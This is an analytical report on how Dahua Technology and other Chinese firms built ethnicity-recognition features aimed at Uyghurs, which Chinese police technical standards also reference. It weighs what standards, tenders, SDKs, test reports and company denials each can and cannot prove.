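# Dahua Technology and ethnicity recognition in Chinese police video standards

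## What is ethnicity recognition, and how do outsiders know about its use in China?

Ethnicity recognition is software that guesses a person's ethnic group from an image of the face. Several Chinese companies have developed it, mostly for police video surveillance, and many of their documents name the Uyghurs as the group to find. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of about 11 million who live mainly in Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China. Technical standards from China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, include a field for the ethnicity of a person on camera. Dahua Technology, one of the world's largest camera makers, appears among the drafters of such standards. Outsiders know about the software mostly from documents and have rarely seen it run.

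### From camera to police screen

Software on the camera or on a server looks for faces in each frame of video and cuts them out. Each face then goes to a classifier, a program that engineers have trained on thousands of faces labelled by hand, here as "Uyghur" or "not Uyghur".

The classifier returns a score for each label, usually a number between 0 and 1. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) gives an example from Kingsoft, a Chinese cloud company, whose guide for programmers shows a sample face with a 48.7% score for Uyghur. That score is the software's confidence about one face, not a measure of how often the software is right.

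Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software applies the label. At a threshold of 50%, the Kingsoft face stays unlabelled, and at 40% the software records it in the database as Uyghur. A lower threshold correctly labels more of the Uyghurs who walk past but also mislabels more people who are not Uyghur.

The label is stored in the record of that face as an attribute, like age, gender or glasses. A government buyer in Gansu province asked for automatic labelling of captured faces, with "Han and Uyghur" as the ethnicities (the Han are China's majority). Police can then search the database by ethnicity. SenseTime, a face recognition company, described in a 2019 patent application how a user could look for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard by entering those traits. The label can also trigger an alert without a search. Dahua's documents for Heart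 of City, its policing software, list "real-time Uyghur warnings", which Healy explains as automatic reports to the police when a camera captures a face that the software classifies as Uyghur. These examples come from different companies and buyers, so they illustrate the steps but do not describe one working system.

### How it differs from face recognition

Face recognition checks whether two images show the same person. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. This requires a reference picture, such as an identity card photo or one from a police watch list, and a good match gives police a name. Ethnicity recognition labels a person's ethnicity without identifying them, so it needs no earlier picture and can label people who have never been in a police database. Police can combine the two by using ethnicity labels to narrow a crowd and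 face recognition to identify the people left.

Healy argues that ethnicity recognition is a separate product from face recognition, although sellers often market it as an extension. He considers it a significant investment because a developer needs thousands of Uyghur faces that people have picked out and labelled, which he estimates likely takes thousands of hours. An engineer can save much of that work by reusing parts of an existing face recognition network, or a dataset that somebody else has built. Such datasets exist. Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019) reproduced a reporter's post about a database of Uyghur faces from a research paper. But Healy's main point still holds, because a network that only compares faces has no output marked "Uyghur", and somebody has to decide to add one and then find the faces to train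 it.

### Xinjiang and Dahua's business there

The label matters because of what Chinese authorities have done to the people it describes. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) reports that from late 2016 the authorities subjected Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement. Credible estimates at the time put up to a million people in "political education" camps. The Chinese government denies persecuting anyone. It says its measures are a defence against separatism, terrorism and extremism, after violence that included the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. It calls the camps "vocational skills education centres", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*.

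Dahua is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Fu Liquan and four others founded it in 2001, according to *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project. Only Hikvision, also based in Hangzhou, sells more surveillance equipment. Setiwaldi puts Dahua's 2021 revenue at $5.1 billion and Hikvision's at $10.1 billion. Healy reports that Dahua had 16,000 employees and operated in more than 180 countries.

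The Chinese state controls Hikvision through CETC, a state-owned military electronics group. Dahua is under private control, with Fu and his wife, Chen Ailing, as controlling shareholders. State-owned firms held 13.3% of Dahua's shares according to Healy's 2021 figure, and a little over 10% according to Setiwaldi's later figures. Setiwaldi correctly calls Dahua "partially state-owned", but the phrase is easy to misread as meaning that the state controls it. She also notes that Fu has served as secretary of the company's Communist Party committee.

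IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance*, from November 2018, counted nearly $1 billion in Dahua contracts across five large government projects in Xinjiang. The largest was worth $686 million, or about $800 for each of the roughly 850,000 residents of Yarkant County. Dahua agreed to spend a year building a video network and street-corner police stations there, and then nine years operating them. The Yarkant figure is the most reliable because Dahua disclosed the contract to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. The total is less certain, since Setiwaldi, drawing on earlier IPVM work, gives about $1 billion for Dahua and Hikvision together. Contract values also overstate what Dahua had delivered by then, because the company reported in 2018 that the Yarkant project had stopped, half built, during a government crackdown on debt. IPVM found no evidence that Dahua directly supplied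 the camps.

In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Dahua and seven other surveillance companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The department said the companies were "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Setiwaldi reports that Dahua "flatly denies the allegations". The listing was an administrative decision, so it is weaker evidence than a court's finding would be.

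### Who found the evidence

Most of the documents about ethnicity recognition became public through IPVM, a research and news organisation in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, that covers the video surveillance industry. Healy is its government director, and he wrote his report as expert evidence for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London with no legal powers. He says IPVM publishes three or four reports each weekday on surveillance technology and the companies that sell it, with an emphasis on exposing unethical use. IPVM often writes its headlines in an angrier tone than that of the documents it publishes.

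Most of the documents come from the companies and the government. IPVM's staff go through tenders (public documents in which a government body lists what bidders must supply), company filings, patents, local Chinese news, and the manuals and code that manufacturers leave on their websites. They found one confidential Huawei report with a Google search and downloaded it from Huawei's site. Companies tend to respond by deleting material. When IPVM asked Hikvision about a map showing a research centre in Xinjiang, the company took the map down. It later deleted advertisements for image-labelling jobs there, which had been open only to Han applicants. Healy concedes that nobody knows which project the labelling was for. After such deletions, later readers have to rely on IPVM's copies.

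The main source of evidence that police have used the software is a New York Times report by Paul Mozur from April 14, 2019. Mozur described a secret system that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs based on their appearance" and keeps records of their movements. According to *'Automated racism'*, The China Project's summary of his findings, police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run software that screened residents 500,000 times in a month to check whether they were Uyghurs. Mozur also reported use in Hangzhou, Wenzhou and Fujian province, all far from Xinjiang, and found that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology.

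The Sanmenxia figure counts screenings, so a commuter who passes the same camera twice a day could account for 60 of them in a month. The number alone doesn't show how many faces the system labelled Uyghur, how many of those labels were right, or whose software it was. Still, it is evidence that police ran such a system, which a product manual can't show.

Human Rights Watch's best-known work on Xinjiang concerns a different system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), and people often cite that work for more than it shows. The IJOP is a police database that collects information about people in Xinjiang and sends officials the names of those it flags. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018), a news release based on procurement notices and interviews, first described it. The database receives data from cameras, some with face recognition, from checkpoints, and from "wifi sniffers"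 that record the identifying codes of nearby phones. It also records ethnicity, but in the documented cases that information came from paper forms. A businessman in Urumqi had to state on an IJOP form how often he prayed and whether he was a Uyghur.

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box". The app's face recognition function checks whether a face matches an identity card photo, or whether the pictures on two documents match. The first edition credited this function to Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, but Human Rights Watch now says on its *Corrections* page that the Face++ code was in the log-in function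 and did not work. The report's original PDF lists 36 "person types" for special attention, among them people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, people whose homes use too much electricity and people who seldom use their front door. None of the 36 is an ethnic group. Checkpoints use cards, phones and faces to find particular wanted individuals.

So the report contains no evidence of ethnicity recognition in the IJOP, but it cannot rule it out because it did not examine the central system. Human Rights Watch did document ethnic targeting by other means. Its *China* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the IJOP had apparently flagged, mostly over their relationships, communications and travel. The organisation is confident that all of them were Uyghurs. The list seems to come from an area where Uyghurs make up 80% of residents,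 so 2,000 names drawn without regard to ethnicity would have included about 400 people who were not Uyghurs.

Officials in Xinjiang could evidently single out Uyghurs without a classifier, because they had forms and home visits, and Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity. Ethnicity recognition is most useful where police have only a picture, such as one from a street camera in a city where few Uyghurs live. The places Mozur named fit this description.

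### What each kind of document can prove

A claim that a company "tracks Uyghurs" can rest on very different material. Healy's report supplies examples of most kinds.

| Evidence | Example | The most it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A police specification with an ethnicity field | An authority specified the function |
| Tender | Yulin, in Guangxi, wanted face analysis with "(Uyghur, Han)" | A named buyer requested it |
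| Patent application | Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2018: passers-by sorted into Han or Uyghur | A company worked out the idea and wanted rights to it |
| SDK (code and manuals for outside programmers) or product manual | The camera maker Tiandy, 2020: "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs" as results | A maker built the function, or at least a place for it, and offered it to programmers or customers |
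| Test report | Huawei and Megvii, 2018: a "Uyghur alarm" passed | The function worked in a trial |
| Contract or delivery record | A signed contract that lists ethnicity recognition | A company sold it |
| Observed use | The Sanmenxia screenings | Police ran it |

Contracts that list ethnicity recognition are the rarest kind of evidence. Dahua's Yarkant contract is good evidence that the company sold surveillance in Xinjiang, but its value and list of building works do not show whether the sale included ethnicity recognition. Tenders do not prove that the function was used either, because the winning bidder may deliver less than the buyer asked for, or deliver a function that nobody switches on.

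According to BioEdge, a Huawei spokesman told the Washington Post that the test report was authentic but "simply a test", and that the product never reached a "real-world application". He thus acknowledged that the two companies had tested a Uyghur alarm but denied that anyone had used it. Checking that denial would take a delivery record, a police log or a witness, because a test report cannot show whether the alarm was later used.

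## What do Chinese police standards say about ethnicity, and did Dahua help write them?

Cameras from different makers can feed one police database only if they all describe a face in the same way. China's Ministry of Public Security therefore issues technical standards that set the name and format of each field in a record. An ethnicity field lets police search for that label whichever company's software produced it, but the standard itself doesn't recognise anyone's ethnicity.

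IPVM reported on 30 March 2021 that the ministry issues these standards, but a different mix of research institutes, police departments and surveillance companies writes each one. In the standards' numbers, GA stands for public security and T for "recommended". The blog Ninety Miles From Tyranny (2021) reposted the opening of IPVM's report.

### From "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" to an unnamed group

The earliest known document, a 2017 draft of a ministry standard for face recognition in surveillance systems, is also the most explicit. Healy reports that its list of face attributes included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". IPVM, which found the draft, wrote in November 2019 that it specified an accuracy of only 70%. Healy says the ministry never published the standard, whereas IPVM had earlier said only that it could not find a final version, which it called a common problem with Chinese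 government records. There is no evidence that the ministry adopted the text. A Dahua SDK contains the same phrase under the same heading, which suggests a common origin but does not show who copied whom.

The ministry did publish GA/T 1400.3-2017 that year. This third part of a series on police video systems covers databases. It lets police search by "personal attributes" that include skin colour and ethnicity, but it names no ethnic group. Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* quotes IPVM as saying that the police standards mention ethnicity only in the context of China's 56 official groups. If so, the ethnicity field could hold any of those groups, including Han, Hui and Uyghur.

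IPVM nevertheless thinks the field is aimed at Uyghurs and Tibetans, and some of its evidence comes from companies that use the field. Bresee, a face recognition firm with the same parent company as the camera maker Uniview, published an explainer on its website about "EthicCode", the field's misspelt English name. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, IPVM says the explainer ties the code to Uyghurs and Tibetans. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* says the explainer also mentions Han people. It also reports that Uyghurs were the only group listed under the ethnicity code in Uniview's SDK.

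This is good evidence of how two related companies used the field, but weaker evidence of what the ministry intended. Identity cards and official forms already record ethnicity, so a police database might well include it even if nobody had Uyghurs in mind. The unpublished draft is much better evidence of intent than the published standard.

A later national standard, GA/T 1756-2020, sorts skin colour into white, black, yellow, brown and other. It was approved in November 2020 and took effect in May 2021, according to Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. Such broad categories would probably do little to separate Uyghurs from Han, so the standard is better evidence of racial sorting in general than of a search for Uyghurs.

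Local authorities also have their own standards. Healy lists one from Henan province, DB41/T 1514-2017, among those with the same or similar requirements. He also describes a Xinjiang standard for police video databases that has a field for how confident the system is, from 0 to 100, that a person belongs to an unnamed ethnic group. Identity cards list ethnicity without a score, so this field makes sense only if software is estimating ethnicity.

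Healy gives that standard's number as DB4403/T 43-2020, which can't be right for Xinjiang. The prefix DB4403 belongs to Shenzhen, in the far south-east, and appears on the cover of the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification of comparision and retrieval distance function for face feature* (2021). Xinjiang's prefix is DB65, which appears on the Xinjiang Administration for Market Regulation's *Guidelines for setting up video surveillance for hazardous waste environmental management* (2024).

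Healy most likely conflated two documents. In *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*, a news report on IPVM's findings, Asher-Schapiro counts Henan, Xinjiang and Shenzhen separately. Healy gives no DB65 number, so the 0–100 score could come from either the Xinjiang standard or the Shenzhen one. Citing the score as proof of what police in Xinjiang ordered would first require finding the clause in a document numbered DB65.

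### The Shaanxi standard, field by field

Shaanxi, the province around the city of Xi'an, offers a more recent example. Its provincial police proposed DB61/T 1885-2024, which took effect on 24 October 2024. The Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification for Objects Attribute Description of Public Safety Video Analysis* (2024) is a seven-page document, mostly tables of what software should record about people, faces and vehicles in police video. The face table has 31 rows, of which these describe the person's appearance most directly:

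| Field | Name in the record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | GenderCode | Required |
| Age (upper and lower limit) | AgeUpLimit, AgeLowerLimit | Required |
| Ethnicity | EthicCode | Optional |
| Hairstyle and hair colour | HairStyle, HairColor | Required |
| Glasses: yes, no or uncertain | isGlassWeared | Required |
| Facial hair: yes or no | IsMustache | Required |
| Type of facial hair (eight kinds) | MustacheStyle | Optional |

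A second table covers the whole person, with 41 rows on such things as clothes, shoes, bags and umbrellas. It has no ethnicity field, and neither table has a field for skin colour. The Shaanxi standard also requires face and person records to conform to two annexes of the national standard, GA/T 1400.3-2017, so fields missing from the provincial tables, such as skin colour, may still apply.

The natural reading of the Shaanxi standard is that software fills in the ethnicity code by analyzing the face. The standard covers video analysis, which it defines as extracting images and their attributes from a continuous video stream, and the face table comes under the heading "face attribute recognition". In a general police database, the code could instead be copied from an identity card. The standard does not require software to determine ethnicity from the face, sets no accuracy level for the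 label, and does not mention Uyghurs.

Some surveillance standards that Dahua helped draft do not list ethnicity. *Technical Requirement for face capture equipment of security protection systems* (2020), published by the China Security and Protection Industry Association (CSPIA), recommends that cameras output attributes "such as" sex, mask, glasses and hat. But the list is open-ended, and the attributes must follow the format of GA/T 1400.3-2017, which includes ethnicity. CSPIA's *For face recognition task video surveillance camera image quality assessment methods* (2021) has no attribute fields. It describes a laboratory test in which cameras film four model heads on a rotating frame under different lights.

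The Beijing Administration for Market Regulation has also issued a draft standard for consultation on behalf of the city's police and data bureau, *Technical requirements for intelligent application adaptation of video and image sensing*. The draft is undated but cites a national standard from 2025. It labels its vehicle tables as subsets of those in GA/T 1400.3-2017, so the 2017 standard still shapes newer ones. A subset can leave fields out, so this link alone doesn't show whether Beijing's face records will include an ethnicity code. The draft also takes many of its codes from a newer national standard on data items for public security video, GB/T 44297-2024, which is the place to check whether the ethnicity field will be kept.

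### What "recommended" and "optional" mean in practice

All the published police standards here are labelled "recommended", but they can be binding in practice. Healy quotes a supplier of standards who warned that "'Recommended' is not voluntary, it should be treated as 'mandatory'". The supplier sells copies of standards and is not much of a legal authority, but public contracts work in a way that supports the point. Once a buyer writes a standard into a tender, a bidder has to meet it to win. Asher-Schapiro gives the example of a November 2020 tender for a small "smart" housing project in Beijing, which required suppliers to follow a standard under which the cameras' software can sort people by hairstyle, ethnicity and skin tone. A standard can also make another one binding, as Shaanxi's does with GA/T 1400.3-2017.

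"Optional," by contrast, applies to a single field inside a standard. According to Asher-Schapiro, IPVM said that people in practice treat the optional ethnicity features as requirements too. The Shaanxi police found nearly the opposite. In 2023 they were preparing a companion standard on video analysis systems, and the drafting group explained why in a note, the Shaanxi Public Security Department's *地方标准《公共安全视频解析系统技术规范》编制说明* (2023).

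The province had built a network of cameras and police image databases under Sharp Eyes, a national surveillance programme. The drafters found that the attributes in those databases varied widely from place to place, and that many that police needed were missing. They blamed the national standards, including GA/T 1400, for making so many attributes optional. Without a requirement, they wrote, the police had no control over equipment makers or the local authorities that built the systems.

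The note does not mention ethnicity, so it can't show how often that field was empty. But it comes from a police-organised group that had no obvious reason to make the databases look worse than they were. Greg Walton, who studies live Chinese police databases at the Canadian think-tank SecDev, similarly told Asher-Schapiro that many databases already have fields for details such as race, skin colour and eyebrow length, but that police do not always fill them in. He thought the standards showed the government's "aspirations" for the data it wants.

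The 2024 Shaanxi standard looks like part of the remedy. It makes sex, age, hair, glasses and facial hair compulsory but leaves ethnicity optional, although the police had complained the year before about what happens to optional fields. IPVM's rule that optional means required clearly doesn't hold for this standard. The standard doesn't explain why ethnicity is optional. Perhaps the police did not much want the label, did not trust the software to get it right, or preferred not to put such a requirement in a public document.

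Buyers can still require an optional function, and some did. IPVM's November 2019 article lists 12 government projects that required Uyghur recognition, dated from January 2018 to October 2019. The projects were in 11 provinces and province-level regions, none of them Xinjiang. Most of the named buyers were police, from the Gansu provincial department down to a county force in Fujian that was adding 350 video channels. One buyer was a court in Guangxi, and another project was for a paramilitary police squad on guard duty in Qingdao. The list also includes Shaanxi, where police in Jingbian County asked for the function in December 2018, almost six years before the provincial standard.

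IPVM's list contains at least one error, since it names the Jingbian police as the buyer for a housing project in Jiangsu, hundreds of miles to the east. That puts one buyer's name in doubt but hardly affects the overall pattern. IPVM argues that there were almost certainly more than 12 cases, because tender documents stay online for a limited time.

Its further claim, that the tenders carried out a central plan set out in the 2017 draft, is less well supported. The three tenders Healy quotes specify "Uyghur, Han", "Han and Uyghur", and "ethnicity" with "Uyghurs" as a separate item. None uses the draft's wording, "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The buyers may have followed guidance from the ministry, but they could also have taken the function from a sales brochure. The tenders also did not show who supplied the software, as IPVM acknowledged, so they are not evidence against Dahua in particular.

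### Who wrote them

According to Biometric Update, IPVM's March 2021 report named Dahua, Hikvision and Uniview as co-authors of GA/T 1400.3-2017, and the face recognition company Yitu as a co-author of GA/T 1756-2020. In an earlier investigation of Uniview, IPVM said that the company had co-authored six police standards on ethnicity and skin colour, but later corrected the number to two. The standards are therefore best checked one at a time.

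| Standard | Ethnicity or skin colour | Companies named as drafters |
|---|---|---|
| GA/T 1400.3-2017 | Both | Dahua, Hikvision and Uniview, according to IPVM |
| GA/T 1756-2020 | Skin colour in five categories | Yitu, according to IPVM |
| CSPIA, face capture (2020) | Neither among its examples | Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei, Megvii, Yitu and others |
| CSPIA, image quality (2021) | Neither | Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei and others |
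| Shaanxi DB61/T 1885-2024 | Optional ethnicity code | Dahua, SenseTime and six others |

Dahua answered the March 2021 report by email. It said it was "false" that it had helped draft government standards for detecting individual ethnic groups, and denied any part in "creating the database section of the document that mentions ethnic groups". Techdirt counted this among the companies' "very carefully worded non-denials", which is a little unfair, because Dahua did deny something specific. But the denial is narrow. Dahua didn't say it had no part in the document, and a standard that names no ethnic group is arguably not one for detecting "individual" groups.

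The phrase "database section" is also unclear. Asher-Schapiro, who reported the statement, does not say which document Dahua meant. If it was GA/T 1400.3-2017, the phrase is ambiguous because the whole document is titled "database technical requirements". Dahua may have meant an annex that defines the fields, in which case it could have worked on the rest. Or it may have meant the entire third part of the GA/T 1400 series, in which case it was denying any role in a standard that IPVM says lists it as a drafter. Dahua could have clarified this by saying which pages it worked on.

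The 2023 Shaanxi note suggests that a named drafter could have had nothing to do with a particular section. The provincial police organised the work and set the framework. Zhejiang Liyuan, a company, wrote the technical content, collected comments and revised the drafts. The other organisations, including Dahua, discussed the text, made suggestions and edited parts of it. A company in that position might not have written anything about ethnicity, but it would have read the draft and had several chances to object. The group met four times between April and August 2023, and the note records no major disagreements.

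The note concerns the companion standard, but the same division of labour probably applied to the one with the ethnicity code. Of the note's 12 main drafters, 11 are also among the 17 named in DB61/T 1885-2024, which lists Zhejiang Liyuan first among the companies and Dahua second. Being listed also seems to require more than attending meetings, since Hikvision attended the launch meeting in April 2023 but is not a named drafter of the 2024 standard.

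The Shaanxi police standard, which has an ethnicity field, lists Dahua among its 12 drafting organisations, so in that sense the company did help write it. Nobody has shown that a Dahua employee proposed or wrote the field, and the Shaanxi group may have carried it over from the 2017 national standard, where IPVM found a similar code. But the defence Dahua gave in 2021 would be hard to repeat here. One drafter of a long standard may never touch some of its sections, whereas the Shaanxi standard is seven pages of attribute tables, with "EthicCode" on the fourth page.

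## What did Dahua's products offer, and how did the company answer?

Between November 2020 and the summer of 2023, outsiders found labels for race, skin colour or Uyghur ethnicity in six sets of Dahua documents and programs. Most of the material came from Dahua's own websites. Some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest, and Dahua's explanation changed from one discovery to the next.

### The SDK, the police platform and the race filter

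In November 2020, software security engineer Serge Bazanski made the first discovery, the line "EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR = 1" in a software development kit that Dahua had posted online. Such lines define what the numbers sent by a device mean. If a camera puts a 1 in the ethnicity field, another company's program can display it as "Uyghur". Borak reports in *Chinese surveillance giant expanding in the US attracts scrutiny* that Uyghur was the only ethnicity named in the code.

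Dahua took the code down soon after Bazanski tweeted about it. The company told the South China Morning Post that it sells no products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function".

Bazanski doubted that the line was an accident. He told Borak that makers tend not to change an SDK once it is released, and that "you don't put things there accidentally or just in case". He is probably right, but deleting an entry can break customers' programs, so an entry may remain after the function it was for has been removed. The line is therefore good evidence that Dahua had at some point built the function or planned to, but much weaker evidence of what it was selling in late 2020. Dahua's denial was in the present tense, so it could have been literally true.

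That defence is harder to make for the documents that IPVM shared with the Los Angeles Times for its February 2021 article, *Major camera company can sort people by race, alert police*. Many were on Dahua's product support portal. A document on Heart of City, the policing software, dates from December 2019, and one from March 2020 mentions "real-time Uyghur warnings". Both date from after the US added Dahua to its Entity List in October 2019. The March document is only eight months older than the denial.

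The Los Angeles Times found that the warnings needed equipment able to "support reporting Uighur attributes". The label therefore most likely came from ethnicity recognition, which analyzes the image, though police software could also get a person's ethnicity by matching the face to an identity record.

Another warning was for "non-local Uighurs". A face doesn't show where someone is registered as living, so this warning presumably also needed a match with residence records. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* describes an internal test report from March 2019 in which the warning passed. This is the strongest evidence about Dahua's products because it shows that a function worked in a trial. But the pass may mean only that the alert appeared when a record carried the right labels, and it doesn't show how often the software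 labelled faces correctly.

The guide to a different Dahua police tool lists "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the people police can track. IPVM suggested that a full beard or visits to a mosque might count as signs of this. But the category appears under the heading "police data", so it was more likely a list for police to fill in than something a camera would detect. The listing is evidence of what Dahua was willing to build for the police, but not of ethnicity recognition.

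Dahua did not comment to IPVM or the newspaper. The material disappeared from its website about 30 minutes after IPVM got in touch, according to Chinascope, a news digest on China. Four months later, in a dispute with a trade association, Dahua said the "core allegations" of a "single outlet", apparently IPVM, were false. It did not say which documents it meant or what was wrong with them.

The Los Angeles Times could not establish whether anyone had used these features, but some other accounts present them as in use. Biometric Update's headline says Dahua's systems send warnings to police, and Setiwaldi's briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project states as fact that camera networks alert police when they detect Uyghurs. Both quote the phrase "real-time Uyghur warnings", which comes from product documents that can't show whether any police force received a warning.

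The same newspaper report covered SmartPSS, a Dahua program for looking through camera footage on a computer. For some users, the program included a "race" filter alongside filters for age, gender, masks and beards. Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs an Australian security company called Calamity Monitoring, found it while searching footage to help police with a criminal case. He was "absolutely appalled" and said his company would stop working with Dahua.

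The filter's categories were probably yellow, black and white, plus two codes for faces without a result, as listed in an archived Dahua SDK. These are racial labels, and the filter had no particular connection with Uyghurs. Of the six finds, it is the only one that a customer reported seeing in software he already had. Dahua had therefore delivered at least the menu option, though this doesn't prove that any camera supplied data for it. The filter is also hard to reconcile with the November denial, which holds only if sorting by race is not an "ethnicity-focused" function.

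### Four cameras and a "basic feature"

The earlier evidence concerned software, but in October 2022 Maye and Rollet reported for IPVM, in *Dahua Race and Skin Color Analytic Cameras*, that the specifications of four Dahua camera models included detection of "race", "skin color" and "Xinjiang/Tibet" facial attributes. The last label presumably means Uyghurs and Tibetans, since millions of Han also live in Xinjiang.

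This time Dahua accepted that the text was genuine. Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs* quotes the company as saying it was "deeply troubled and concerned" and grateful to IPVM for pointing out "this error".

Copying between specification sheets could explain why four models had the same mistake, but somebody had to write the line first, and "Xinjiang/Tibet" is an odd thing to invent for a function that never existed. An SDK and a set of police documents had also suggested earlier that such a function existed. The company's explanation would have been much easier to believe with an account of where the wording came from or an outside test of the cameras.

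IPVM responded with an open letter urging Dahua's employees to resign. Dahua had said in one of its denials that it had not developed such solutions "for commercial use", and IPVM concluded from this qualification that Dahua had developed them for the government. That doesn't follow, because selling to the police is also commercial, and the wording would equally fit research that never became a product.

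In a statement on its American website, probably from late 2022, Dahua wrote that collecting features such as skin colour and ethnicity could in theory improve artificial intelligence, and that "our engineers did conduct related research in the past". It said it had never provided the technology to any customer "for the purpose of racial or ethnic identification". Dahua had not mentioned such research in its 2020 denial.

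IPVM's next report on the subject, from 31 July 2023, covered only skin colour. IPVM gave a copy to Voice of America (VOA), a US government-funded broadcaster. According to VOA's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'* (2023), Dahua was selling cameras with skin colour analytics in Germany, France and the Netherlands. That claim rests on IPVM's work, but VOA's reporters themselves found a guide for programmers on Dahua's Chinese website that listed the skin colour types as "yellow", "black" and "white".

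Dahua told IPVM that identifying "general categories of skin color" was "a basic feature of a smart security solution", like identifying height, weight or hair colour. IPVM replied that the feature was uncommon in mainstream products and that Dahua had previously denied offering it. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told VOA that she seriously doubted the feature was legal under European data protection law, which restricts the use of data that reveals racial origin.

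The sixth find also dates from around the middle of 2023. IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* describes a guide for programmers who connect other software to Dahua's security platform for housing estates. The guide's sample person is a Uyghur man whose religion is listed as Islam. Cameras cannot detect religion from a face, so the example is most likely a resident's record that somebody typed in. It suggests that Dahua expected building managers or police to keep such details about residents, but it is weak evidence of ethnicity recognition.

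No new Dahua product document with an ethnicity label appears to have come to light from 2024 to late 2026. Dahua may have dropped the function, or it may only have become more careful about what it put online. In December 2024 it disclosed that it and its subsidiaries had ended contracts for five government projects in Xinjiang, all from 2016 and 2017, as Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* reports. Some of the projects were still running when Dahua made the disclosure. They are probably the same five that IPVM had counted in 2018. The withdrawal doesn't show whether any of them included ethnicity recognition.

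### How Dahua's answers fit together

Dahua has replied to particular reports and also keeps general denials on its websites. These include *Questions on Facial Recognition Technology*, which its American branch updated on 9 December 2022, and *Statement on Recent Media Reports* (2023), a letter to British and Irish customers. The table compares the company's main answers.

| Date | Dahua's answer | What it leaves open |
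|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | It does not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused" function | Past products, research, functions with a wider focus |
| October 2022 | The specifications of the four cameras contained an error | Where the wording came from |
| Probably late 2022 | Its engineers did research, but no customer got the technology for ethnic identification | Supply for some other stated purpose |
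| December 2022 | It never developed a product "designed to identify or otherwise target any specific ethnic group" | Research, and products that label several groups |
| February 2023 | It never sold technology "designed to target a specific racial or ethnic group" | Products that label several groups |
| July 2023 | Skin colour analysis is a "basic feature" | Anything about ethnicity |

Dahua has consistently said that it sells nothing aimed at a particular ethnic group. It did not call any document a forgery in these answers. Most of the answers could also be true together if read narrowly, since a camera that sorts everyone into yellow, black and white doesn't "target" a single group, and research is not a product.

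The narrow reading fails for the police software, however. A "Uyghur warning" singles out one group by name, and Dahua had a test report and support documents for it. This is very hard to reconcile with Dahua's December 2022 claim that it had never developed a product to identify a specific ethnic group. Dahua could have argued that the warning never got beyond testing, as Huawei did about its own alarm, but it did not do so in any of these answers. A mistake in a camera specification also does not explain why the function passed a test.

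Dahua also changed its account of skin colour. In the long statement, it grouped skin colour with ethnicity as a sensitive feature that its engineers had once researched. By July 2023, it was describing skin colour as an ordinary trait like height. It is unclear whether the "error" Dahua referred to in October 2022 included skin colour, which the four specifications listed along with race and "Xinjiang/Tibet". If Dahua meant that all three were errors, it was now defending something it had called a mistake nine months before.

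The wording of Dahua's promises also varies. On its *Our Commitments* page, still online in 2026, the company promises never to "develop" solutions that identify a single ethnic group. Its British question-and-answer page, *Facial Recognition Technology*, contains both that promise and a weaker one, never to "sell" them. Careless drafting is the most likely reason, but a company that admits to past research on ethnicity can keep a promise not to sell such solutions much more easily than a promise not to develop them.

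### How Dahua compares with other makers

Several other Chinese companies had similar functions in their documents.

| Maker | What the documents contain | The most it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | A camera that labels ethnicity "(such as Uyghurs, Han)", with at least 90% accuracy (2019) | Hikvision marketed the function |
| Uniview | An SDK with Uyghurs as the only group under the ethnicity code | Uniview built a place for the label |
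| Huawei with Megvii | A "Uyghur alert" that passed a joint test (January 2018) | The function worked in a trial |
| Tiandy | "The Uyghurs" as a possible result, beside three races (2020) | Tiandy built a place for the label |
| Alibaba | "Cloud Shield", which Healy says could recognise Uyghur faces in online images | Alibaba had the function for checking online content |

Hikvision's page is the most explicit advertisement of the group. It had been on the company's Chinese website for seven months when IPVM asked about it in November 2019, and Hikvision deleted it without comment. The 90% figure covered every attribute from glasses to ethnicity.

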